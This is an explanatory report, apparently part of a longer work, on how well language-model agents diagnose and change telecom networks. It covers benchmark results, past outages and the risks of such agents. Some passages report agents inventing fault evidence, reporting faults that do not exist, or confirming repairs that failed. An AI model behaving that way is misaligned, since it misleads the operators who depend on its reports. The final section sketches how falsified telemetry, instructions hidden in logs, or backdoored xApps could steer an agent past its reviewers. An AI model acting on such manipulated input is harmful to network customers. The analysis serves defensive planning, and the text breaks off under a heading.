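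Part of that lead probably comes from the model's training. One of the GSMA tests is to identify which 3GPP working group is responsible for a document, and Wang and colleagues trained their model on questions of the same kind. They removed a training question only if it exactly matched a test question, so close variants may have stayed in. The general-purpose models had no such training. The score therefore shows that a fairly small model can learn these tasks well, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar one.

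Some of the tests are also short. In January 2026, the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* had results for 1,000 questions on one test and only 100 on each of three others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 46 out of 100 on one of the short tests. The standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 99), or about five percentage points, so the model's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be between 36% and 56%. Two models that score five points apart on a 100-question test may be equally good.

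### Finding the cause of a fault

Researchers usually test diagnosis by breaking something in an emulated network, which runs real routing software on ordinary computers. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents NIKA, a set of 640 such incidents covering 54 kinds of problem. The emulated networks are data centres, campuses and internet providers, without any radio equipment. In the main test, each model worked on 150 incidents twice and had to decide whether anything was wrong, which device was at fault and why.

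| Model | Detected the fault | Found the device | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 found the right device in 97% of link failures but only 58% of cases where traffic or programs were competing for resources. Network size had little effect on detection, but the device and the cause were harder to find in larger networks. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

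The scores may also be too low because NIKA sometimes failed to create the fault it was supposed to test, as Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) discovered in *SADE*. An agent could then lose marks for not finding a fault that wasn't there. In 39 runs on the networks they had used to design their own agent, it received the lowest mark 17 times. After they made sure that each fault was present, it received the top mark in all 39. This shows how much a faulty benchmark can distort a score, but it doesn't predict how the agent would do on other networks.

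SADE is an agent that follows a fixed troubleshooting procedure. It collects evidence layer by layer and matches the symptoms to a family of faults before it commits to a cause. On 523 incidents from networks it had not seen in development, it submitted a correct answer 382 times. An agent with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but without the procedure got 271 right. The gap came partly from runs that ended without an answer, because the agent without the procedure used up its 20 turns in 15.3% of incidents, compared with 4.2% for SADE. Two products built on the same model could therefore have quite different error rates.

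In both of these tests, something is always broken. Real tickets are often vague or mistaken, and sometimes the network is fine. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 ticket scenarios for eight emulated networks and ran each of three agents three times on every scenario. A language model graded each diagnosis from 0 to 1, with 70% of the mark for getting it right and 30% for the explanation.

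When the ticket described a real fault accurately, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.94. The GPT-5 agent scored 0.94, while the same type of agent found only 55% of causes in NIKA. The tickets probably account for much of the difference, since agents in NIKA start without one. FaulT-Bench also gives partial credit and checks that each fault is present. The agents did nearly as well when a ticket blamed the wrong device or cause, because they could observe the real fault's symptoms directly.

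The agents did much worse on healthy networks. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent reported a fault that did not exist, counting only runs in which it gave an answer.

| Ticket about a healthy network | SADE | Claude Code | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, with a suspected cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical and unsure of the cause | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Unsure, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

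The agents had usually disproved the customer's complaint, but they kept looking until they found a harmless quirk in the network and blamed that. An agent with permission to make repairs could act on such a diagnosis and damage a working network. SADE, the most methodical of the three, did worst on the technical tickets, possibly because its checklists gave it more things to find. Claude Code ran out of turns in 49% of runs with the vaguest tickets, so its 74% figure covers only about half of those runs.

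Evidence from live networks is scarcer. Wang and colleagues, who built NIKA, cite a finding that BiAn, Alibaba Cloud's assistant, correctly located the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. It pointed engineers to the wrong place in the other 16 or so. The figure covers only locating the fault, and it comes from a cloud provider's network rather than a telecom operator's.

For radio faults, the main public test is GSMA's TeleLogs, which uses 5G data. In GSMA's 2025 results, a version of Google's Gemma model fine-tuned by AT&T scored highest. The training questions for TelecomGPT-R1 suggest that such tests can be narrow, because they offer eight possible causes of slow downloads, such as an antenna that points too far down or a car moving too fast. An engineer with a live fault has no such list, and the cause may be in the transport network or the core.

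### Writing a configuration

TeleYAML, another GSMA test, measures how well a model turns a plain-language request into a structured configuration file. The top models scored below 30 in the same 2025 results. GSMA concluded that operators should combine general models with specialised components, which is close to the division of work described in the last section.

The 89.64% average for TelecomGPT-R1 does not contradict the low TeleYAML scores, because none of the seven kinds of test that Tavakkoli and colleagues list involves writing a configuration. A supplier could truthfully advertise a score of nearly 90% on GSMA's leaderboard for a model that cannot write a usable configuration file. But the TeleYAML result is about a year old, and the best models of late 2026 may no longer score below 30.

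Results also vary greatly with task difficulty. In *NetArena*, Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025) list an earlier configuration test, NetConfEval, in which correctness had already reached 100% on 3,200 tasks. They argue that such fixed tests are unreliable because a model may have seen the questions in training. NetArena instead generates new tasks each time, such as adding switches to a data centre without letting capacity fall below a minimum.

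### Changing a running network

NetArena also requires agents to fix a broken route or an access rule on an emulated network. Software checks the result and the safety of every step, so an agent fails on safety if it restores one link but disables a healthy one along the way. On large, realistic tasks, the agents averaged between 13% and 38%. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, so these percentages describe an earlier generation of models. Their method is still useful because NIKA includes no repairs and FaulT-Bench grades only what the agent proposes.

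In *MX-AI*, Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues (2025) connected a group of language model agents to a working 5G testbed with an indoor base station, a core network and three test devices. With GPT-4.1, the system carried out 100% of actions correctly and took 8.8 seconds on average.

Of the test's 50 requests, 40 were questions about the state of the network, such as how many devices were connected. The 100% comes from the other 10, which were simple commands such as creating a network with a given name, deleting a device, or setting a slice to 10 Mbps. None of these commands required the agent to work out what was wrong or decide whether a change was wise.

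A model that gets all 10 actions right could still have a failure rate as high as about 26%, by the formula for trial periods given earlier. The actions were also too easy to separate good models from poor ones. Six of the seven models with results got all 10 right, including one with 3 billion parameters that scored only 1.9 out of 5 on the 40 questions, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.1.

When Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues (2026) presented MX-AI at a conference the next year, they reported results for 150 requests, again with 100% accuracy on actions. Their summary does not give separate counts for questions and actions, but even if all 150 requests had been actions, a true failure rate of 2% would still be plausible.

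The comparison between the system and human experts measures only the time it takes to start an action. The agents find the right file, write the change and issue the command faster than the experts do, but the comparison doesn't show that the agents choose better actions.

Other evidence on live changes is thin. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run closed loops. GSMA has opened a testbed where its members can compare 10 language models and four telecom agents, including one for troubleshooting, but its announcement gives no scores.

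### Small models near the base station

Operators may want to run small models on their own equipment near the antennas, because small models answer faster and the data stays in the network. In MX-AI, the model with 3 billion parameters took 1.3 seconds per request, compared with 12 to 14 seconds for local models of about 70 billion. The small model could carry out a clear command but described the network badly, so it would be a poor choice for deciding which command to give.

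Tavakkoli and colleagues tested how well 17 language models answer telecom questions when given the relevant passage from a standard or manual. Two other language models judged the answers. The table shows some of the results before and after training on telecom data.

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 billion | 22.2% | 30.7% |
| 1.2 billion | 66.4% | 73.8% |
| 8.3 billion | 72.5% | 79.0% |
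| 14 billion | 60.7% | 65.7% |

The best of the 17 models, with 27 billion parameters, reached 87.8%. Size did not reliably predict accuracy, since the model with 1.2 billion parameters beat one more than ten times as large. The training improved every model, but not enough to make up for a weak starting point. A model that scores 79% still gets about one answer in five wrong when given the right passage, and an agent in a live network first has to find that passage.

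Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *6G Needs Agents*, tested models for use on phones, at the network edge and in the core. No single model was fast enough, accurate enough and able to handle enough requests at once. They also tried quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on smaller hardware. Quantization affected some models more than others, so an operator would have to retest a model after shrinking it. They recommend different models for different places, so each place would have its own error rate.

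### Six ways an agent goes wrong

Some kinds of agent mistakes are much easier to catch than others, but an average score doesn't show which kinds an agent makes. All six kinds described here can happen without an attacker.

An agent may misidentify the cause of a fault. In some NIKA incidents, GPT-5 detected persistent transmission errors and full queues but reported only "transient congestion". An engineer who believed that diagnosis would wait for the problem to pass. A wrong diagnosis can also sound convincing. Wang and colleagues, who trained TelecomGPT-R1, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could give fluent, consistent explanations based on fault evidence they had made up.

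An invented command or parameter is easier to catch. If an agent tries to set a field called "max_power" on a base station whose software has no such field, the tool rejects the request. GPT-5 made errors of this general type in only 0.7% of its tool calls in NIKA, about one for every five incidents, and most were minor mismatches. The danger is greater when the agent writes commands as free text, because an invented value can happen to be valid.

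An agent that misreads a request can issue a valid command that does the wrong thing. One MX-AI request was to set a slice's "guaranteed and maximum throughput" to 10 Mbps. If an agent changed only the maximum, the network would accept the command, but the customer would not get the guarantee.

An agent can reason well and still take the wrong action if its data is out of date. For example, if an engineer manually raises a slice's limit from 10 to 30 Mbps and the agent still has the old figure, it may try to fix a shortage that no longer exists. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues reduced such errors by sending every configuration change to the agents' database as it happened. They found that the quality of the agents' answers depended more on this kind of engineering than on model size.

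An agent can also take the right step at the wrong time. Restarting a site's main router may be the right repair, but if the backup router is still starting up, the site has no working router. A test that checks only the final state would count this as a success once both routers are running.

Finally, the agent may confirm a repair that didn't work. One of the faults in the SADE tests was a filter that blocked requests to a DNS server, which translates website names into addresses. The server was running and responded to a basic connection test, so an agent that restarted it and ran only that test would close the ticket while customers still couldn't open a website. To check the repair, the agent would have to look up a name as a customer's phone does.

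### Why a lower error rate can still mean more errors

Agents can make far more changes than engineers, so the error rate alone doesn't determine how many faulty changes reach the network. If an operator makes N changes a day, a share e of them is wrong, and a check catches a share c of the wrong ones, then the number that gets through each day is

N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose engineers make 100 changes a day and get 99% right, so one change a day is wrong. Agents then take over and make 10,000 changes a day at 99.9% accuracy. Their error rate is a tenth of the engineers', but they get 10 changes a day wrong. If a check such as the conventional software described in the last section catches 90% of those errors, one wrong change a day gets through, as before.

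These numbers are invented, and no benchmark in this section demonstrates 99.9% accuracy on changes to a live network. The calculation also uses a fixed number of changes, though the operator can choose it. If the agents made only the 100 changes a day the engineers used to make, there would be one error every ten days on average, even without the check. The other 9,900 changes are worth making only if their benefits justify the added risk.

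The average is a fair guide to any one day only if errors are independent. In that case, an operator with an average of 10 wrong changes a day would see more than 20 on only about one day in 600. But agents often share a model, a database and a set of instructions, so one flaw can affect many decisions at once. The average would also be 10 a day if the agents made no errors on 99 days out of 100 and made 1,000 wrong changes on the other day because a supplier's update had changed the meaning of a counter.

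The check also becomes less predictable, because it will probably catch either all or none of 1,000 errors that have the same cause. If it misses one such batch in ten, 1,000 wrong changes reach the network about once every 1,000 days. The average is one a day, the same as with the engineers, but the operator would typically go a couple of years with no wrong changes reaching the network and then have 1,000 in one day.

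Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose nine of the day's 10 wrong changes each slow service for 100 people for one minute, and the tenth cuts off a million people for an hour. The nine cause 900 person-minutes of disruption in total, and the tenth causes 60 million. A check that caught the nine but missed the tenth would catch 90% of the errors but prevent less than 0.002% of the harm.

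## How small errors became large outages

On several phone networks, a single bad change has cut off a million people or more. Regulators and the companies later explained how a mistake in one router or one piece of new equipment spread so far. Where investigators have found a cause, it was an engineer's mistake, neglected or faulty equipment, or conventional automation. None of these outages is evidence of a language model agent failing, but an agent would change the same equipment under the same procedures and would need the same network to repair the damage.

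### Rogers: a deleted filter

In July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers was partway through a seven-phase upgrade of its core network. Its routers used one protocol, BGP, to learn routes to other companies' networks and another, OSPF, to share routes among themselves. A filter on the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core, limited which routes passed from BGP into OSPF. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, during the sixth phase, staff deleted the filter while cleaning up configuration files. These details come from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator.

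Without the filter, the distribution routers flooded the core routers with routes from the wider internet. The core routers ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes. Rogers carried its mobile, home internet and landline traffic through the same core, so all three services failed across the country for more than 12 million customers. A limit on how much routing data each core router would accept could have prevented the crash, but Rogers hadn't set one.

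Rogers's review process first rated the upgrade as high risk. But the rating software lowered a change's risk rating after earlier successes, and by the sixth phase the upgrade was rated low risk. At that level, nobody had to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from higher up.

The repair was slow because engineers reached the routers through a management network that ran over the failed core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff struggled to phone each other because most used Rogers phones. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company was sending other operators' SIM cards to its remote sites. Engineers couldn't see the error logs at first. They had made several changes that night, suspected two of them, and concentrated on the core routers that had crashed instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them. They took about 14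 hours to find the cause, and the whole outage lasted about 26 hours.

A large proportion of Rogers customers could not reach 911. The base stations were still transmitting, so many phones stayed attached to a network that could not connect their calls. Some calls got through over the older 2G and 3G systems, and some newer phones searched for another operator. Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that run the 911 networks.

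### KDDI: a 15-minute fault and a 61-hour outage

Six days earlier, the Japanese operator KDDI had a longer outage, which began when engineers replacing a router overnight set a route wrongly and interrupted voice calls for about 15 minutes. KDDI said the engineers had followed an outdated procedure that the approval process had not caught. They then restored the old configuration.

By that time a large number of phones had lost their registration, the record the network uses to locate each phone and route calls to it. When they all tried to register again, their requests overloaded the subscriber database and the switches that handle 4G voice calls, and some of the records in the two systems no longer matched. Engineers limited traffic so that the systems could catch up. They eventually found that six of the 18 voice switches were sending the database a stream of unnecessary requests, and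 disconnected those switches.

The disruption lasted about 61 hours and affected voice service for roughly 23 million people. Kaneko, the minister responsible, told reporters that the outage had hindered emergency calls during a severe heatwave, with a typhoon approaching (Euronews, 2022). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications later gave the company a stern warning.

Most safety plans for agents call for reversing a bad change quickly. KDDI's engineers did this, restoring the old settings within minutes, but customers' service took longer to return.

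### AT&T Mobility: everyone disconnected at once

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added new equipment to the live network to expand its capacity. The equipment had the wrong settings, and other equipment passed the error into the network. Three minutes later, the network went into "protect mode", an automated response that cuts connections to stop a fault from spreading. This disconnected every device from voice and 5G data service.

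The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) recorded more than 125 million affected devices and 92 million blocked voice calls. Over 25,000 calls to 911 failed. Phones that show "SOS" can normally still make emergency calls, but during this outage only those connected to another operator's mast could.

AT&T's rules required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody reviewed it. One employee prepared the faulty settings and another loaded them, and no software prevented them from being loaded without a recorded review. Laboratory tests had also missed the error. AT&T has since adopted procedures that don't allow maintenance to begin until someone confirms that the required reviews have taken place.

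Engineers took almost two hours to remove the new equipment, but the outage lasted at least 12 hours. As at KDDI, the phones all tried to register at once and overwhelmed the systems that handle registration. Engineers restarted some of these systems and closed off access to others. AT&T gave priority to FirstNet, the network that American emergency workers use, and had FirstNet's infrastructure running by 5 a.m., but didn't notify its customers until 53 minutes later. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., although some 911 calls kept failing through the afternoon.

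In a later notice to operators, the FCC wrote that recent outage data showed companies need to prepare carefully for any change to a live network, whether a new platform, a software update or a new configuration.

### Optus: only the emergency calls failed

The Australian operator Optus had hired the equipment maker Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls. Nokia's engineers had upgraded 15 without trouble and began the next shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025. An engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided, as a precaution, to take the firewall out of service first, but nobody diverted its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls.

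During an Optus outage, about 75% of calls to 000, Australia's emergency number, failed for almost 14 hours in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. These figures come from Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about Kerry Schott's independent review for the Optus board. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports about 600 blocked calls, while ACMA (2026), the regulator, alleges in court that Optus breached its obligations on 1,005 occasions. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) links two deaths to calls that did not connect.

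The timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect also contributed. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 so that one model of phone could retry sooner after a failed call. Other Australian operators are thought to use between 150 and 600 seconds. Schott found no other significant difference in how Optus and its competitors handled emergency calls.

Unlike AT&T's faulty change, the Optus change had been reviewed. RNZ (2025) reported that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia then selected a 2022 procedure that did not include diverting the traffic. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure without noticing the missing step. The change went ahead labelled "no impact", and the inventory listed the firewall as low risk.

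Nokia and Optus also each received an alert during the work. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a false alarm caused by the upgrade. Optus staff asked Nokia whether the Optus alert was related to the upgrade, and nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the firewall afterwards did not notice that more calls were failing.

Two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said the company's telemetry had looked normal and that it did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Schott's review later found that Optus did monitor emergency calls, but only as a national total, which could hide a regional failure. Six hundred calls over 14 hours is about 43 an hour, which would also have been hard to notice in any measure that included ordinary calls.

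Schott blamed a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers carried out the procedure that Nokia had chosen and approved, and that the review doesn't explain why that choice seemed right. An agent that never skips a step would remedy carelessness, but it would still have blocked the same calls if it had followed this procedure perfectly.

### Amazon Web Services: automation against itself

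In October 2025, automated processes interfered with each other at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. Their design resembles the third approach to agents, in which one component plans and another acts, although the processes were conventional software and AWS is not a phone network.

The fault was in the system that kept the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently in different locations and put the lists into effect, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. In AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company explains what happened on the night of 19 October:

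1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just gone live.

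DynamoDB's main address now pointed nowhere. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours.

The whole disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers depended on DynamoDB, and during the failure it gradually lost its "leases", the temporary records of which servers it controlled. When DynamoDB returned, there were so many leases to renew that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the machines in stages.

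New servers then came into use before they had received their network settings. Automated health checks failed these servers and removed them, but passed them a moment later and put them back. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays caused another automatic system to take working capacity out of service. Engineers restored the capacity by switching that system off.

### Outages in 2026

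A wrong date caused a nationwide outage at the Australian operator Telstra on 8 July 2026. During planned maintenance on equipment that supplies the time to the mobile network, a GPS card reset itself and began sending out the year 2006, according to Michael West Media's *Audit identifies cause of Telstra’s nationwide outage* (2026). A known quirk of GPS may explain the year, although this is an inference. The satellites broadcast the week as a number that restarts every 1,024 weeks, and a receiver with old firmware can mistake one cycle for another. Counting back 1,024 weeks from the outage gives November 2006.

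TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* reported that the supplier had issued a notice in 2022 and that a support company sent a reminder in January 2026. Telstra had not updated the card. Telstra's early investigation indicated that staff had not properly documented a change to the timing equipment's configuration, which should have led to a new risk assessment. In *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*, Telstra accepts that nobody clearly owned the timing system and that it lacked staff with enough expertise. These gaps delayed the diagnosis.

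The outage disrupted trains and electronic payments as well as calls. SBS News' *Revealed* (2026) reported more than 600 unsuccessful emergency calls, and the external investigators found eight more. Telstra said its welfare checks on the callers found no adverse outcomes. The investigators also found that the outage began nearly an hour earlier than Telstra identified at the time.

Verizon's network in the United States failed for at least ten hours on 14 January, affecting millions of customers, many of whom could not call or text. Two weeks later, the FCC opened an inquiry with *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026), seeking public comment on issues including whether phones in SOS mode could reach 911. The FCC did not give a cause in the notice. A more recent Optus outage, which led police to carry out welfare checks, resulted from a hardware failure, according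 to iTnews' *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange*.

In November, systems at Microsoft, Apple and the US aviation regulator failed within days of each other. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) considered whether the cause was a coordinated attack, faster software changes or a weakness overlooked for years. These organisations are not phone operators, so their failures would be only indirect evidence about telecom agents even if an AI system had been involved.

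The investigations of the Rogers, AT&T, Optus, Telstra and AWS outages name no AI agent as a cause. These findings don't show that agents are safe, because in most of these cases probably no agent had the power to make the change. They also don't settle whether an agent was a cause of Verizon's outage. To attribute a failure to an agent, investigators would need a log that separates the agent's commands from those of engineers and scripts.

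### One change, many devices

All of these companies had spare equipment. Telstra runs time servers in Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, and Rogers had duplicate routes between the sites of its core. Spare equipment protects a network when one machine breaks, but it helps much less when a working machine sends out wrong information that the others accept. AWS ran its three independent Enactors for resilience, but the fault could not have occurred with only one.

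Trying a change on a few sites first has a related weakness, because the early sites may not contain the condition that causes the failure. By the formula given earlier for trial periods, Optus's 15 successful upgrades in a row were compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The five successful phases at Rogers would have been compatible with a rate of up to 45% even if they had been identical to the sixth, which they were not. Optus's next upgrade also differed from those before it, because Nokia's engineers had not taken a firewall of this type out of service in the previous six upgrades.

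Rogers's software relied on past success when it rated risk, and an operator could easily repeat that mistake with agents. NGMN's proposal to give agents more responsibility as their scores improve also relies on past success. If an agent has safely changed a thousand antenna settings, its score should not lower the risk rating of a change to a routing filter. That rating should depend first on how much of the network the change could affect.

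### Protection that cuts off customers

Rogers had no limit on the routes its routers would accept. A limit could have contained the error by rejecting the excess routes without affecting the rest of the network. AT&T had a safeguard, protect mode, but it shut off much more than a router limit would. It disconnected everyone nationwide, and the company had not prepared for what would follow when protect mode ended.

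Automatic checks can also turn a small loss of capacity into a large one. If ten servers are each running at 70% of capacity and a faulty check removes three healthy ones, the other seven have to run at 100%. If the check removes one more, the load on the remaining six rises to 117% of capacity, so they slow down, fail their own checks and are removed too. After its outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity the checks can remove at once.

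An agent that isolates suspicious equipment would need the same kind of limit. Isolating one base station is usually a sensible precaution, but if the agent misreads a counter that every base station reports, it could isolate them all.

### The arithmetic of a signalling storm

Signalling is the exchange of control messages that lets a phone register, move between cells and make calls. A signalling storm is an overload caused by many devices trying to register or reconnect at once. Xona Partners describes storms as one of the most common root causes of outages for mobile operators.

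Suppose 10 million phones lose service and the core network can register 20,000 a second. Even if requests arrived at exactly that rate, registering every phone would take 10,000,000 / 20,000 = 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. In practice, they arrive much faster. If each phone without service tries again every 15 seconds, demand starts at 10,000,000 / 15, or about 667,000 requests a second, which is 33 times capacity.

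If refusing a request took no effort, the core could still register 20,000 phones a second and ignore the rest. In practice, it has to receive and read a message before refusing it. Let C be the core's capacity, D the number of requests a second, s the number it accepts, and r the work of refusing a request as a share of the work of accepting one. Then

s + r(D − s) = C

The table shows how a small change in r affects the recovery.

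| Work of refusing a request, compared with accepting one | Phones registered per second at the start | Time to register nearly all of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | About 8 minutes |
| 1% | About 13,500 | About 10 minutes |
| 2% | About 6,800 | About 13 minutes |
| 3% | None | Never, unless phones stop trying |

At 3%, refusals use all of the core's capacity. These numbers are invented, and real phones retry less often. After five failed attempts, a 4G phone by default waits 12 minutes before starting again. But a real registration involves several messages and systems, and an attempt that fails near the end wastes all the earlier work. Attempts can also expire while waiting in a queue, as the server leases did at AWS.

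The remedy is to let phones reconnect gradually. If the operator spreads the 10 million phones over ten minutes, about 16,700 arrive each second, which is within capacity. Rogers learned this from an outage in April 2021, so in 2022 it limited how quickly phones could register, region by region, and removed the limits once the network looked healthy. AT&T was not prepared for the congestion, and its customers waited for hours after engineers corrected the original error.

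Agents could make a storm worse. An agent that sees thousands of failed registrations might restart the registration system, which would disconnect phones that had already registered. Another might treat each affected cell as a separate fault and reset it. Conventional software should therefore control how quickly phones rejoin the network, and agents should not have permission to restart shared systems until the storm has passed.

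### Repair tools that need the network

Engineers usually repair networks remotely, which requires a working connection. Rogers lost its management network, its operations centre's connection and its employees' phones to the same fault. At AWS, engineers had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours.

An agent would add to these dependencies. It needs fresh telemetry, a way to send commands, and a connection to the language model, which often runs in another company's data centre. If any of these relies on the failed network, the agent may stop working just when the operator can reach the fewest engineers, or it may keep working from outdated measurements. The second case is more dangerous if the agent can still send commands, because it can make changes based on old data.

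Rogers has since built a separate management network, with backup connections from other companies. An agent would need to use that network too, and a smaller model on the operator's premises could replace the main one if it is unreachable. The operator would have to test the smaller model specifically on outages. Engineers would still need a way to work without either model.

A phone can usually place an emergency call through any operator, but this backup works best when the phone's own network disappears completely. In the Rogers outage, the core network failed while the radio signal remained, so many phones did not try other networks. One possible response is to switch off the base stations deliberately, which pushes phones onto other networks. An agent with the goal of keeping cells on the air would leave the base stations on, and it might appear to be succeeding on a dashboard of radio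 measurements.

### What an agent might have changed

The table asks what an agent with suitable access could have done in each outage. All of it is inference from the published accounts.

| Outage | What an agent might have prevented | What it might have repeated | What it might have sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Traced what the filter did before anyone deleted it | Deleted a filter that looked like clutter | Finding the cause, if it could reach the logs |
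| KDDI | Noticed that the procedure was out of date | Followed the old procedure exactly | Finding the switches that sent excess requests |
| AT&T | Compared the new settings with the design rules | Loaded settings that nobody had reviewed | Removing the equipment, but not the registrations that followed |
| Optus | Noticed that no step diverted the traffic | Dismissed the alerts as a side effect of the upgrade | Spotting a regional rise in failed emergency calls |
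| Telstra | Matched the supplier's notice to the installed card | Missed a change that was not in the records | Tracing the wrong date back to its source |
| AWS | Found the timing flaw in a review of the software | Acted on a check that had gone out of date | Diagnosis, by less than an hour |

Most entries in the second column involve reading and comparing documents, which language models do well and which an agent could do without permission to change the network. Telstra had the notice about its GPS card for about four years. An agent that compared supplier notices with the inventory each week could have flagged the notice many times, although someone would still have had to prioritize the update.

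The Optus alerts would be a harder test for an agent. In the FaulT-Bench experiments described in the last section, agents tended to report faults in healthy networks. An operator that tuned its agent to raise fewer false alarms would also make it more likely to accept an innocent explanation. At Optus, the explanation that the upgrade had caused the alert was reasonable and even partly correct. The agent would have needed to test it, for example by checking emergency calls in each state separately, but Optus's monitoring did not show them by state.

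An agent can also spread an error faster than engineers would. Nokia's engineers worked through the firewalls over time, and only one was blocking emergency calls when the failure was discovered. An agent using the same faulty method could have taken many firewalls out of service in one night. AT&T's nationwide outage began three minutes after the change, so an engineer monitoring an agent would have had little chance to step in.

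Faster repair would have helped some operators much more than others. Rogers spent 14 hours of its 26-hour outage looking for the cause, and an agent that compared the night's changes with the routers' logs might have saved many of those hours. But the agent would have needed a separate management network to reach the logs, and Rogers didn't have one. At AT&T, reversing the change in one minute instead of nearly two hours would still have left tens of millions of phones trying to register. More registration capacity would probably have shortened that outage more than any agent.

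These cases also bear on the three views of how much an agent should do. The Optus outage is evidence against relying on approval, since three people reviewed the procedure and all missed the same omission. The AT&T outage supports using conventional software as a gate, because a rule that refused any change without a recorded review would have stopped the faulty settings from going live that night, though the reviewer might still have missed the error. The Rogers outage supports fixed limits on the equipment itself, which work whether an engineer, a script or an agent makes the mistake.

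The AWS outage shows that separating the planner from the software that carries out its plans is not enough. Each Enactor checked its plan only once, before it started. Belter and Głąbowski describe approvals that lapse when conditions change, which are meant for this kind of delay. The second check has to be part of the same operation as the change, because another process can act in even a short gap between them. The same applies when an engineer approves a plan at two o'clock and an agent carries it out at four.

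## What happens when the measurements are falsified

Telstra's mobile network accepted 2006 as the current year because the date came from its own timing equipment. That error was an accident, but someone could also supply false data on purpose. An agent that acts on telemetry might then make harmful changes even though nobody had broken into the agent or altered its instructions.

Suppose an agent may switch off a cell's second carrier when the cell is less than 20% full, and an attacker falsifies the measurements of a cell that is 70% full so that it appears 10% full. The agent proposes switching off the carrier. An engineer who reviews the proposal sees 10% on the dashboard, the policy engine finds no violation, and the digital twin, which starts from the same measurements, predicts no overload. If the false reports continue after the change, the monitoring software detects no problem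 and doesn't roll it back. Accidental errors in the data can also mislead an agent, but an attacker can choose the value that passes the most checks.

Bilal and colleagues treat compromised evidence and attacks through text as separate threats. False numbers can cause errors in any software that uses them, including automation that operators have run for years. Instructions hidden in a log or a ticket affect only software that processes language, so language model agents introduce this risk to networks that did not have it before.

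### Where false data can enter

| Data the agent reads | Who could falsify it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signal measurements from phones | Someone who controls one phone or many | Modified phone software |
| Load and performance reports from base stations | The company that runs the cell, or an intruder | Control of the cell or of the link that carries its reports |
| Logs and tickets | Anyone whose words end up in them | Often only a customer's ordinary access |
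| Data that third-party xApps and rApps write | The app's developer, or someone who tampered with the app | An app that the operator has installed |
| Messages from other agents | Anyone who has misled one of those agents | No further access |

A single phone has little effect on a cell's average reported signal strength. If one of 200 phones reports a value 20 dB too high, the average rises by 0.1 dB. But that phone's own report largely determines where the network connects it, and someone who controls many phones could also shift the average.

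Applications, called xApps, are a less obvious source of false data. xApps on the same controller share a database, so one with write access can change what the others read. An xApp can also come with a hidden flaw. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes a market in ready-trained xApps that is growing because training a good one costs more than many operators can afford. An operator that buys one can't easily tell what its developer trained it to do in rare situations.

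Agents can pass false data to each other. If a radio agent accepts a false measurement, the supervising agent receives the resulting diagnosis from an agent it trusts and may never check the measurement. The position paper *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) favours giving agents a central role but warns that an attack at the edge of the network could spread to the transport and core networks through the protocol that connects the agents.

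### False numbers

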